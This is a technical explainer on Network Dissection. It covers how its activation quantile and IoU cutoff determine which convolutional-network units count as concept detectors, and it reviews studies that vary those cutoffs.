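# Activation and overlap cutoffs in Network Dissection, and how they change the count of interpretable units

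## How Network Dissection decides that a unit detects a concept

Network Dissection, which a group at MIT published in 2017, is a method for finding which parts of an image-recognition network respond to things people have words for, such as grass or wheels. A layer contains hundreds of units, each responding to its own learned pattern, and the method scores every unit against a long list of visual concepts. The result for a layer is usually one number, either how many units match a concept well enough or how many different concepts those units cover.

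In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ranked four network designs by the number of different concepts their units detected, with ResNet at the top and AlexNet, the oldest, at the bottom. They also mixed the 256 units of one AlexNet layer together by a random rotation, which loses no information, and the number of concepts fell by 80%. They concluded that individual units are meaningful, and not just an arbitrary choice of axes.

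In earlier work, people looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and wrote down what the patches had in common. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, points out that this does not scale to networks as large as ResNet. People could judge by eye, but a program needs one numerical cutoff for how strong a response must be to count and another for how closely the response must match a concept.

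Network Dissection examines convolutional networks, in which each unit applies one small filter at every position of the layer's input. The results form a grid called the unit's activation map, where a high value means that the pattern the unit responds to is present at that position. In conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the map is 13 by 13, so each image yields 169 activation values per unit. The pattern is learned in training, and nobody knows in advance whether it will correspond to something with a name, such as a dog's head.

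### The annotated images

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues built by merging five existing collections of annotated images and giving matching labels a common English name. It has 1,197 classes of six kinds: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. (Zhou and colleagues' class counts for the six kinds add up to 1,376, probably because some names fall under more than one kind.) For most classes, annotators outlined the concept pixel by pixel, and the outlined area is the concept mask. Scene and texture labels, such as "closet" or "zigzagged", apply to a whole image, so their mask is the full frame. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can belong to several masks at once, so the leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black. The number of images per class varies widely, averaging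 38 for scenes, 491 for objects and 59,250 for colours. A unit that responds to something missing from the list, such as the corner of a room, cannot be given the right label, however consistently it responds.

### From activations to a score

The procedure starts by running all the Broden images through the network and saving every unit's activation map. This requires no training and no change to the network.

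Next comes the decision about what counts as firing. Activation values have no common scale, and a value of 20 may be ordinary for one unit and extreme for another, so a single activation value for all units would make little sense. Bau and colleagues fix a share instead. For each unit k they pool its activations over all positions of all images and find the value T_k that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of those positions:

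P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

Here a_k is the activation of unit k at a position, T_k is the unit's activation threshold, and 0.005 is the activation quantile, q. Conv5 has 169 positions per image, so a unit fires, or exceeds its threshold, at less than one position per image on average. A unit that responds to something rare fires on scattered patches and stays below its threshold in most images. Because the definition makes every unit fire at 0.5% of positions, whether it is a clean car detector or has no discernible pattern, the fact that a unit fires is not evidence that it detects a concept.

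The activation map is much coarser than an annotator's outline of a horse, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it to the resolution of the concept mask. They use bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. The activation mask consists of every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T_k, and a pixel just over the threshold counts as much as one far above it. The mask covers approximately, not exactly, 0.5% of the pixels because the threshold is calculated from the coarse map but applied to the enlarged one. According to its documentation, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the program, gives slightly different results from the original because it uses a quicker routine to enlarge the map.

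The score itself is intersection over union, or IoU: the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number of pixels in at least one of them. Write M_k(x) for the activation mask of unit k on image x, and L_c(x) for the mask of concept c on the same image. Then

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images. The score is 1 if the two masks coincide everywhere and 0 if they never touch. Note that the summing comes before the division, so this is not an average of per-image scores. One image in which a bus fills the frame can weigh more than a dozen with a bus in the distance.

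For each concept, Bau and colleagues score a unit only on images that have at least one label of the same kind (an object label for "car", a texture label for "striped"). They do this because the source collections are labeled for different things, and a photograph from the texture collection has no outlines of objects in it. If such photographs counted toward object concepts, a unit that fired on grass in one would look wrong only because the grass isn't labeled. Restricting the images this way also means that the share of scored pixels on which a unit fires can differ from 0.5% and can vary between objects and textures.

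Each unit now has an IoU score for every concept in Broden. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04. A unit may exceed this cutoff for several concepts, but Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring one.

### A worked example

Take an invented unit and three concepts. The images with object labels contain a million pixels in all, and those with texture labels 200,000.

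| Concept | Scored pixels | Activation mask | Concept mask | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car (object) | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 23,800 | 0.050 |
| road (object) | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 63,000 | 0.032 |
| chequered (texture) | 200,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 200 | 5,400 | 0.037 |

The union is the sum of the two masks' areas minus their overlap, which would otherwise be counted twice. For cars, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,200 = 23,800, so the score is 1,200 / 23,800 ≈ 0.050. Car has the highest score and it exceeds 0.04, so this unit is a car detector.

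The unit's firing overlaps more with road (2,000 pixels) than with car (1,200 pixels). Road scores lower because it covers three times as much of the images as car does, and all the road where the unit does not fire counts toward the union. Car passes the cutoff by a small margin. If its overlap had been 961 pixels, its score would have been just under 0.04, and since neither of the other concepts passes, the unit would not have counted as a detector.

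Calling this unit a "detector" also overstates its accuracy. Of the 5,000 object-image pixels on which it fires, 3,800 show no car, and it misses 94% of the car pixels. Scores this low are normal for the method. Even among the ResNet units selected for display on the project page of *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, the IoU is 0.293 for a train unit, 0.216 for a dog unit and 0.142 for a house unit.

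### Detectors, unique detectors and shares of a layer

These verdicts can be counted in two ways for a layer, and both counts appear in the title of the program's own report on an AlexNet conv5, MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The number of detectors is 102, the number of units that pass the cutoff. The number of unique detectors is 64, the number of different concepts those units match. It is lower because several units often share a concept. For example, six of the 102 match grass and five match trees. (The 64 includes "skyscraper" twice, once as an object and once as a scene.) Either count can also be given as a fraction of the layer's 256 units, which here is 40% for detectors and 25% for unique detectors.

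The choice of measure matters when layers differ in size or in how much their units repeat each other. Another report, MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, covers a third convolutional layer. That layer has about as many detectors as the conv5 layer (101 against 102) but far fewer unique detectors (38 against 64), since ten of its units match the texture "grid" and nine match grass. Its unique detectors amount to 10% of its units.

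Zhou and colleagues prefer the number of unique detectors because they think it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. Their comparison partly supports this concern about size. ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG has the most relative to its number of units. VGG's last convolutional layer has 512 units, while that of their ResNet has 2,048. They also widened AlexNet's conv5. Increasing it from 256 units to 768 added many unique detectors, but increasing it further to 1,024 and 2,048 added few, so unique detectors must make up a smaller fraction of the units at those widths.

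Changing a cutoff can affect the number of detectors and the number of unique detectors differently. In MIT CSAIL's report for the conv5 layer, the first unit below the IoU cutoff matches "track", which another unit already detects. Lowering the cutoff just enough to include it would raise the number of detectors to 103 and leave the number of unique detectors at 64. Including the next unit, which matches the new concept "floor", would raise both. Changing the activation quantile has less predictable effects because it changes every activation mask and can give a unit a different label. The number of unique detectors can then rise or fall while the number of detectors stays the same.

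Two totals for the same layer may differ even when both cutoffs are the same, because the counting rule can also vary. A plotting script in the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released takes a unit's best concept within each of the six kinds of concept, so a unit that scores above 0.04 for both an object and a texture adds one to each total. The reports on single layers count each unit once.

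### The two chosen numbers

Most of what goes into a score comes from the network or the annotators, but a person chose the activation quantile of 0.005 and the IoU cutoff of 0.04. Both are defaults at the top of the main script that Bau and colleagues released.

The program applies the two cutoffs at different stages. It uses the activation quantile to determine which pixels to tally, so changing the quantile requires another pass through the whole dataset, and the script has no command-line option for it. It applies the IoU cutoff only when it writes its report. A user can change that cutoff with one option, or recount from the saved scores without running the program again. This makes the quantile easier to leave unchanged and forget about.

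Zhou and colleagues say the tight quantile is meant to bring out a unit's response to narrow concepts, and Bau and colleagues say the IoU cutoff changes the counts but not the order in which networks rank. In Bau's later code, the script *dissect_all.sh* keeps the IoU cutoff at 0.04 but loosens the quantile to 0.01, which doubles the area on which every unit fires.

In the conv5 report, 102 units count as detectors at an overlap cutoff of 0.04. Another sixteen score between 0.035 and 0.04, so lowering the cutoff to 0.035 would raise the count to 118. This raises the question of how much a reported count depends on the network and how much on the activation and overlap cutoffs.

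## What the two cutoffs allow: the arithmetic of overlap

Part of the answer requires no measurements, because the definition of IoU already limits which concepts a unit can match. Three quantities are enough to work out these limits, each of them a share of the scored pixels. The activation mask covers a share q, the concept covers a share p, and the overlap between them covers a share i. (For now, assume that the mask covers exactly the share that the activation quantile specifies.) In terms of these shares,

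IoU = i / (q + p − i)

In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) still give 0.005 as the common quantile. They write the denominator as the active area plus the part of the concept that the unit misses, or q + (p − i). The denominator therefore counts every pixel on which the unit fires and every concept pixel on which it doesn't.

### The highest score a concept can reach

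The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two masks. The score is therefore highest when one mask lies entirely inside the other. The overlap then equals the smaller share and the union equals the larger one:

maximum IoU = min(q, p) / max(q, p)

Suppose that sky covers 20% of the scored pixels and a unit fires on 0.5% of them, all of them sky. Its IoU is only 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, too low to count as a sky detector. IoU is also low for very small concepts, because the unit fires on many more pixels than the concept covers. If doorknobs cover 0.01% of the pixels, a unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels, including every doorknob pixel, has an IoU of 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02.

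To pass an IoU cutoff c, a concept's share must lie between c × q and q / c. For the usual cutoff of 0.04, the limits are:

| Activation quantile q | Smallest concept share | Largest concept share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 0.005 | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 0.04 | 0.16% | 100% |

Loosening the quantile shifts this range upward, so some concepts that were too common can now pass, but some rare ones no longer can. For example, a concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels can pass at q = 0.01 but not at q = 0.04. Raising the IoU cutoff narrows the range from both ends. At q = 0.005, a cutoff of 0.05 allows only concepts that cover between 0.025% and 10% of the pixels.

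The class counts for Broden give a rough idea of the share of pixels its concepts cover. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so colours average 9.1% of pixels each. Every image with a texture label has at least one of 47 textures across its full frame, so textures average at least 2.1% of the pixels in those images. The same reasoning gives at least 0.2% for the 468 scenes. The 584 objects probably average no more than 0.2%, since many pixels have no object label and few have two.

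At q = 0.005 all these averages fall within the detectable range, but the average for colours is close to the upper limit, and some individual colours are probably above it. If the five rarest colours together cover 15% of the pixels, the other six average 14%, and no unit can count as a detector of a colour that common, even if it activates only on that colour.

The quantile is easy to change by accident. In the code that Bau and colleagues released, *labelprobe.py*, which tallies the overlaps, has its own default quantile of 0.01. Running it separately without setting that option raises the upper limit from 12.5% to 25%.

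Because of the ceiling, a high score also limits how small or large a concept can be. The train unit on the Network Dissection project page has an IoU of 0.293. If it fires on 0.5% of the object pixels, trains must cover between 0.15% and 1.7% of them, because any other share would keep the IoU below 0.293.

### Overlap by chance

A unit whose firing has nothing to do with a concept will still overlap with it somewhere. If the activation mask falls on the images independently of the concept, a share p of the active pixels will land on the concept on average, and the expected overlap is q × p. This gives

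chance IoU = qp / (q + p − qp)

(Strictly, this is the IoU at the expected overlap. With many images it is nearly the same as the expected IoU.)

The invented unit from earlier fires on 5,000 of a million object pixels, and cars cover 20,000. By chance it would overlap with cars on 100 pixels and score 100 / 24,900 ≈ 0.004. Its actual overlap is 1,200 pixels, twelve times the overlap expected by chance.

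Chance IoU rises with the size of the concept and reaches its maximum, q, only when the concept covers every pixel. At q = 0.005, the usual cutoff of 0.04 is at least eight times chance for every concept. At q = 0.01 it is at least four times chance, and at q = 0.04 chance IoU can equal the cutoff. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so chance IoU can't exceed p either. A concept covering less than 4% of the pixels therefore has a chance IoU below 0.04 at any quantile. Only concepts that cover more than that, such as common colours or large surfaces like sky and wall, can pass the cutoff by chance.

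*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) describes a very loose quantile, with masks that contain the top 5% of each unit's activations, ten times the usual share. It uses Network Dissection to test whether the units most sensitive to adversarial examples (images altered to mislead a network) are also interpretable. In the study, most of the 100 most sensitive units were. At the 5% quantile, however, chance IoU exceeds the usual cutoff of 0.04 for any concept that covers more than a sixth of the pixels. If the study combined these masks with that cutoff, some of the matches to common concepts could be due to chance.

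At q = 1 the mask covers everything, so every unit's IoU for a concept equals that concept's share, p. All units therefore get the same label, the concept with the largest share. If that share is above 0.04, a layer of 256 units has 256 detectors but only one unique detector, whether or not the network is trained.

Between these extremes, a looser quantile adds pixels to a unit's mask, and the score rises or falls depending on how many of the added pixels show the concept. The break-even share is

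IoU / (1 + IoU)

For a unit at the usual overlap cutoff of 0.04, loosening the quantile raises the score if more than 0.04 / 1.04, or about 3.8%, of the added pixels show the concept. A colour of average size covers 9% of all pixels, so even pixels picked at random would raise the score. A unit can therefore become a colour detector at a looser quantile even if its weaker activations are unrelated to that colour. Its score for a rare object will fall unless the weaker activations still fall disproportionately on the object.

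Arithmetic alone can't show how often this happens in real networks, but La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that lowering the activation threshold favours some kinds of label over others.

### What a passing score guarantees

A single IoU score combines two quantities that are easier to interpret. Precision is the share of a unit's active pixels that show the concept, i / q. Recall is the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit fires, i / p. For a unit exactly at an IoU cutoff c, the definition of IoU fixes both:

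precision = c / (1 + c) × (1 + p / q)

recall = c / (1 + c) × (1 + q / p)

The table below gives the precision and recall of a unit at the overlap cutoff, with the usual values of 0.005 for activation and 0.04 for overlap. The last column is the precision divided by p, the precision of a unit that fires at random.

| Concept share p | Precision | Recall | Precision relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
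| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 46 times |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% | 15 times |
| 2% | 19% | 5% | 10 times |
| 5% | 42% | 4% | 8.5 times |
| 10% | 81% | 4% | 8 times |

The same cutoff therefore requires very different precision depending on how many pixels a concept covers. A unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels when only one in thirteen of its active pixels shows that concept, but four in five must show it if the concept covers 10%. For a concept with the average coverage of its kind, the required precision is about 74% for a colour, 20% for a texture and 5% for a scene.

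The invented unit, for example, has a precision of 40% for road and 24% for car. It passes only for car, because the minimum precision is 50% for road and 19% for car.

Whether this is unfair to common concepts depends on whether precision is judged in absolute terms or relative to chance. A person looking at the highlighted patches would probably find a unit that is right 40% of the time more convincing than one that is right 24% of the time. Relative to chance the order reverses, because 24% is twelve times the random rate for cars, while 40% is less than seven times the random rate for road. In the table too, the rarest concepts require the highest precision relative to chance. Higher precision of either kind doesn't always mean a higher IoU, because IoU also depends on how much of the concept the unit misses.

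A unit that passes the overlap cutoff of 0.04 has precision and recall of at least 4% each. They can't both be that low, because 1 / precision and 1 / recall add up to exactly 26 when the overlap is 0.04, so if one is 4%, the other must be 100%. A detector of a common concept can still pass while missing nearly 96% of the concept's pixels. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, a unit that fires on only 0.5% of them must miss more than 96% of the concept, so it can't pass.

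The quantile changes the precision and recall a unit needs to pass, even for units that pass at both settings. The required precision depends only on the ratio of p to q, so doubling the quantile changes it as much as halving the size of the concept. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, the required precision is 81% at q = 0.005, 42% at q = 0.01 and 13% at q = 0.04, while a unit firing at random would have 10%. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, recall becomes the harder requirement as q increases, rising from 8% at q = 0.005 to 35% at q = 0.04.

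Raising the IoU cutoff has a simpler effect, because it increases the required precision and recall by the same factor. Both are a little less than twice as high at 0.08 as at 0.04.

La Rosa and colleagues measured precision and recall, under other names, for the labels that Network Dissection assigns at q = 0.005. Their averages cover all the units they sampled, including those below the IoU cutoff:

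| Network and concept annotations | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ADE20K | 0.05 | 14% | 15% |
| AlexNet, ADE20K | 0.03 | 15% | 13% |
| DenseNet161, ADE20K | 0.05 | 7% | 15% |
| ResNet18, Pascal | 0.05 | 23% | 8% |

ADE20K and Pascal are collections of annotated images, and Broden contains material from both. On average, a unit's label describes less than a quarter of the pixels on which the unit fires. This fraction, called precision, varies a lot. For ResNet18 on ADE20K, its standard deviation is 17 percentage points, which is larger than the mean.

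The ratio of precision to recall equals p / q, so these figures can also be used to estimate the size of the winning concepts. On ADE20K the ratio is between about a half and slightly over one, which suggests that the winning concepts typically cover roughly 0.25% to 0.6% of the pixels. This estimate is rough, because a ratio of averages can differ from the average ratio, but it fits the formula for the ceiling, which allows the highest scores when the concept is about as large as the mask. La Rosa and colleagues also note that most of the Network Dissection labels for ResNet18 were scenes. A scene mask fills the whole image, so a unit that fires on a few patches of each image misses most of it.

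### Where practice departs from the formulas

The largest departure arises because overlap is computed only on images with labels of the concept's kind, and a unit's active share on those images can differ from q. The difference can be large for textures. Zhou and colleagues give an average of 140 images for each of 47 textures, so Broden has at most 6,580 images with texture labels. It has at least 59,250 images in total, because that is the average number per colour. Texture images are therefore no more than about 11% of the total, and a unit that fires only on them must fire on at least 4.5% of their pixels, which is nine times q.

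For such a unit and a texture of average size, chance IoU is about 0.015. The cutoff of 0.04 is therefore less than three times chance, whereas at the nominal quantile it would be at least eight times chance. The precision needed to pass falls from 20% to 6%. Colours don't have this problem because every image has colour labels.

Missing annotations can also lower a unit's precision, because in a scored image a pixel with no object label counts against the unit just as a pixel with the wrong label does. Bau and colleagues considered ignoring unlabelled pixels, but wrote in a code comment that they left this out because it "does not work that well".

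#### Enlarging the map

Enlarging the activation map also changes the active share. Suppose one value on the coarse map is above the unit's threshold T and all its neighbours are zero. Interpolation turns it into a peak that slopes down to zero at the neighbouring grid points, and the area above T depends on the peak's height. This area is 0.6 of a grid cell if the value is twice T, and 1.6 cells if it is four times T. It equals one cell only when the value is about 2.6 times T.

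A unit with a few very strong, isolated responses therefore has a mask larger than q, while a unit whose isolated responses are just above T has a mask smaller than q. The effect is weaker where values above T are adjacent, because interpolating between them never gives a value below T.

#### Units that rarely fire

Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a unit in such a layer is positive at fewer than 0.5% of positions, T, the value at the 0.5% mark, is zero. Bau and colleagues define the mask as all pixels at or above T, which, taken literally, would include every pixel in the dataset. The unit would then score p for every concept, as at q = 1, and would probably count as a detector of something very common.

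The Network Dissection code keeps only pixels strictly above T, so a unit that is never positive has an empty mask and scores zero for every concept. Anyone reimplementing the method from the published formula should check this detail, because without the strict comparison, a layer with many nearly silent units could gain many false detectors.

Even with the strict comparison, these units don't have the intended active share. When T is zero, every pixel within one grid step of a positive value is active, so an isolated positive value covers four cells. If a unit is positive at 0.3% of positions, its mask can cover up to 1.2% of the pixels.

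Very loose quantiles may also run into a storage limit, because *labelprobe.py* by default keeps only the 2,048 highest counts for each image. If all 256 units of a conv5 layer fire somewhere in an image, this leaves eight counts per unit, and an image can easily contain more than eight labelled concepts once colours and parts are included. Far fewer units fire in any one image at q = 0.005, but at a quantile of several percent the program could drop small overlaps and report scores that are too low.

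#### The best of 1,197 scores

The formula for chance gives an unrelated unit's average score for one concept, but Network Dissection keeps the unit's highest score across 1,197 concepts. Even if all the scores are noise, the highest will be well above the average. If a unit's scores were independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.002, the highest of the 1,197 would be about 0.009 on average, more than four times the mean.

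Real scores are neither normal nor independent, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. The noise should be greatest for rare concepts. Bau and colleagues accept labels with as few as ten images, and with so few, a few coincidences can change the score considerably. Adding concepts to the list can raise a unit's best score but never lower it, so a longer list makes the same IoU cutoff easier to pass.

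In this example the best score is far below 0.04, and the standard deviation would have to be nearly six times as large for the average best score to reach the cutoff. But a unit can overlap with a concept more than a random mask would without having learned that concept. A filter that responds to bright, smooth areas will often fire on sky, even if its weights are random, so a realistic baseline has to come from untrained networks.

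## How the activation quantile changes labels and counts

Two groups have varied the activation quantile on trained networks, and both found that units lose object labels and gain colour labels as the quantile loosens, which is what the arithmetic predicts. Zhou and colleagues took this as a reason to keep the quantile tight, while La Rosa and colleagues took it as evidence that a tight quantile leaves out much of what a unit responds to.

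### The sweep from 0.0025 to 0.04

Zhou and colleagues labelled the conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They used quantiles from 0.0025 to 0.04, so the loosest masks were sixteen times as large as the tightest. They found fewer objects at quantiles below the usual 0.005. More units matched generic concepts, such as colours and textures, at quantiles above 0.005 or with no threshold. Object labels in this layer are therefore most common somewhere near the usual value.

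They attribute the loss at the smallest quantiles to objects that the smaller masks miss. This can happen because a unit needs higher precision to pass when its mask is smaller. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the minimum precision rises from 7.7% at q = 0.005 to 11.5% at q = 0.0025. Halving the quantile keeps only the stronger half of the unit's active pixels, and the unit remains a detector only if that half meets the higher minimum.

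They also followed two units across the quantiles. At the usual setting, one was selective for paintings and the other for horses, but at looser settings the best match for both was the colour brown. If brown passes the IoU cutoff at those looser settings, the two units still count as two detectors but only one unique detector.

### How a horse detector becomes a brown detector

The activation quantile can change a unit's label, as in this invented example. Suppose horses cover 0.4% of the scored pixels, brown covers 15%, and the same images have both object and color labels. The overlaps below are shares of all scored pixels.

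| Quantile q | Overlap with horse | Overlap with brown | IoU for horse | IoU for brown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.286 | 0.020 | horse |
| 0.04 | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0.078 | 0.080 | brown |
| 0.10 | 0.36% | 3.00% | 0.036 | 0.136 | brown |

At q = 0.04, for example, the horse score is 0.32 / (4 + 0.4 − 0.32) ≈ 0.078 and the brown score is 1.4 / (4 + 15 − 1.4) ≈ 0.080.

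The unit fires on half of the horse pixels at the tightest setting and on 90% of them at the loosest, but its horse score falls because nearly all the added pixels show something else. Going from 0.005 to 0.04 adds 3.5% of all pixels to the mask. Only one in thirty of these shows a horse, and 22% would have to for the score to stay at 0.286. For brown, the break-even share is only 2%, and 31% of the added pixels are brown, so the brown score rises. At q = 0.10 the mask is 25 times as large as all the horse pixels combined, so even a unit that fired on every horse pixel would score exactly 0.04 and would not exceed the cutoff.

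At q = 0.10, a random mask would have an IoU of 0.064 with brown, which is higher than the invented unit's IoU of 0.036 with horse. The unit would therefore be labeled brown even if it overlapped with brown only by chance. It does respond somewhat to brown, since 30% of its active pixels are brown, twice the 15% expected from a random mask. But its active pixels fall on horses nine times as often as a random mask's would, so the label reflects the weaker of the two associations.

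Zhou and colleagues describe the two real units as generally sensitive to brown, but the label alone doesn't establish this. If brown covers 15% of the pixels, its chance IoU at q = 0.04 is 0.033, and only a score well above that would be evidence of sensitivity.

The tight setting is also biased. At q = 0.005, 60% of the invented unit's active pixels are brown and 40% show horses, so brown is still the more precise label. The unit is labeled horse because horses cover about as many pixels as the mask does, while brown covers thirty times as many.

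IoU doesn't favour broad concepts for a fixed mask. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scoring measures for a bias towards labels that are too broad or too narrow, and IoU was one of five that passed. In one of its examples, a unit fires on the dogs and cats in a set of six animal pictures. Its IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". The drift towards colours in the sweeps therefore comes from the masks, which the quantile determines.

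### Labels for five ranges of activation

La Rosa and colleagues varied the quantile for 100 randomly chosen units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. They used Compositional Explanations, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas's 2020 extension of Network Dissection, which labels a unit with a logical formula such as "water OR river" instead of a single concept. They took the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations, and then shares of the same sizes starting from the weakest positive activations. Colour labels became more common and object labels less common as the top range widened. The ranges taken from the bottom gave a different mix of labels.

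They considered whether larger masks alone could explain the shift, and rejected this for three reasons. One is that a larger mask also overlaps more with small concepts. But as the horse example shows, this doesn't help a small concept once the mask has outgrown it. Another is that colours and objects have similar average areas within an image but move in opposite directions. But colours still cover a much larger share of the whole dataset, because the average colour in Broden appears in over a hundred times as many images as the average object.

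The remaining reason is stronger. Activation ranges of equal size received different kinds of label depending on whether they came from the top or the bottom, and mask size can't explain that. So a unit's weak activations must fall on different things from its strong ones, though this doesn't show whether those things amount to a concept.

To study it, they divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. They set the boundaries with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, because fixed percentiles might split one concept's activations between two ranges. They chose five ranges because ten or fifteen mostly repeated the same labels. In the table, precision and recall mean the same as before, but apply to each range instead of the top 0.5%. A range is "unspecialised" if its label is generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The last column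 gives the share of the network's predictions that changed when they masked the activations in each range.

| Range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% | 13.8% |

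These scores are not comparable with the usual cutoff of 0.04 because each label may combine three concepts, and a longer formula can fit a mask more closely. At the top 0.5% of activations, the average IoU was 0.05 for single concepts and 0.08 for three-concept formulas. The appropriate comparison for the strongest range's score of 0.09 is the 0.08, which is only slightly lower.

#### Default labels

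The IoU is highest in the weakest activation range, where the labels are least informative. When La Rosa and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks, all five ranges received similarly generic labels. They call the labels that the search returns for random activations default labels.

The precision and recall for the weakest range fit this interpretation. If the three colours in a formula cover 54% of the pixels and the range covers 34%, a mask placed at random would have a precision of 54%, a recall of 34% and an IoU of 0.26. The measured average IoU is 0.27, so what the network has learned may contribute almost nothing to the high score.

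Scores in the weakest activation range vary little between units (the standard deviation is 0.02), so practically every unit would pass a cutoff of 0.04, although 93% of them have only a default label. This is the most serious problem with using loose quantiles to count interpretable units, because an untrained network could also get a high count. Finding more detectors at a loose quantile is evidence of a more interpretable layer only if an untrained copy of the network has far fewer.

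Unspecialised activations can lie in the middle of the distribution rather than at the bottom. In a DenseNet161 layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, La Rosa and colleagues found default labels in 95% of the middle ranges, which contain values near zero, but in only 5% of the lowest ranges and 5% of the highest. Strongly negative activations in such a layer may carry information too, but Network Dissection excludes them because it uses only the top of the distribution.

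#### The ranges in between

As activations rise from those with default labels to the strongest, the labels often become gradually more specific. One ResNet18 unit matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. In other units the labels are barely related. For example, one unit's labels go from windmill to closet to amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 15% had related labels in all five ranges. They warn that this judgement is subjective.

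They also noticed that weaker activations tend to surround the objects that the stronger ones cover. Enlarging the activation map could produce some of this pattern by itself, because the values around an isolated peak fall into the middle ranges whatever the unit has learned. A unit that responds only to windmills could then be labeled "sky" in a middle range.

The beam search for formulas is another source of error, because it extends only the few best candidates at each step and can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin, in their work on guaranteed optimal explanations, found that 10–40% of the formulas from such searches were not the best available when concepts overlap, as colours and objects do. Some differences between the labels of neighbouring ranges may therefore come from the search.

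### Do strong activations reveal what a unit does?

The argument for a tight quantile is that strong activations are the most likely to single out a recognisable concept. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured how often labelled neurons respond to images that don't show the labelled concept. For "building", 43% of such images from a Google search produced some activation, but only 12% exceeded an activation threshold of 20%, and 0.2% exceeded one of 60%. For "central reservation", the figures were 85%, 58% and 3%. This supports a high threshold to some extent, but raising the threshold lets fewer images of any kind through. The label becomes more reliable only if images that show the concept drop out more slowly than those that don't.

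The argument against a high activation cutoff is that a network also uses the weaker activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set channels of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image of the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the top-ranked images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the change.

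| Images with the strongest activation | First layer | Last stage | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Strong activations matter more than average, especially in the last stage, where the top 0.2% of images account for ten times their share of the effect. But they are so rare that they account for only a small part of the total. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a description of a unit should cover its whole range of activations, and they extend this criticism to Network Dissection.

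That extension isn't straightforward, because they ranked whole images and Network Dissection ranks positions. In AlexNet's conv5, the top 0.5% of positions could lie in anywhere from 0.5% to 85% of the images, depending on how closely they cluster. The total also adds up changes of either sign, so many tiny effects on ordinary images can outweigh a few large ones. In the masking test by La Rosa and colleagues, hiding only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Hiding the entire strongest range, which includes them, changed 13.8%. By that measure, the top 0.5% accounts for most of the strongest range's effect, but a mask limited to it misses the four other ranges, each of which affects a similar number of predictions.

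Neither result shows that weaker activations have a meaning of their own. The best evidence for that is individual units that respond to different things at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng describe a ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A count based on the strongest activations would probably list this channel under snow or skiing and omit the dog-like animals. Another channel responds to different types of birds at different levels, so a single label leaves out much less.

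The same two researchers had met the problem in an earlier paper, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which labels units automatically from the images that activate them most. Its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images drawn from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different concepts, only slightly related to the label, even for the most interpretable units. The paper notes that this is partly to be expected, because the dataset has few images of each concept. In ImageNet's validation set, each class has 50 of the 50,000 images, or 0.1%, so even a perfect detector of one class would run out of matching images at that point.

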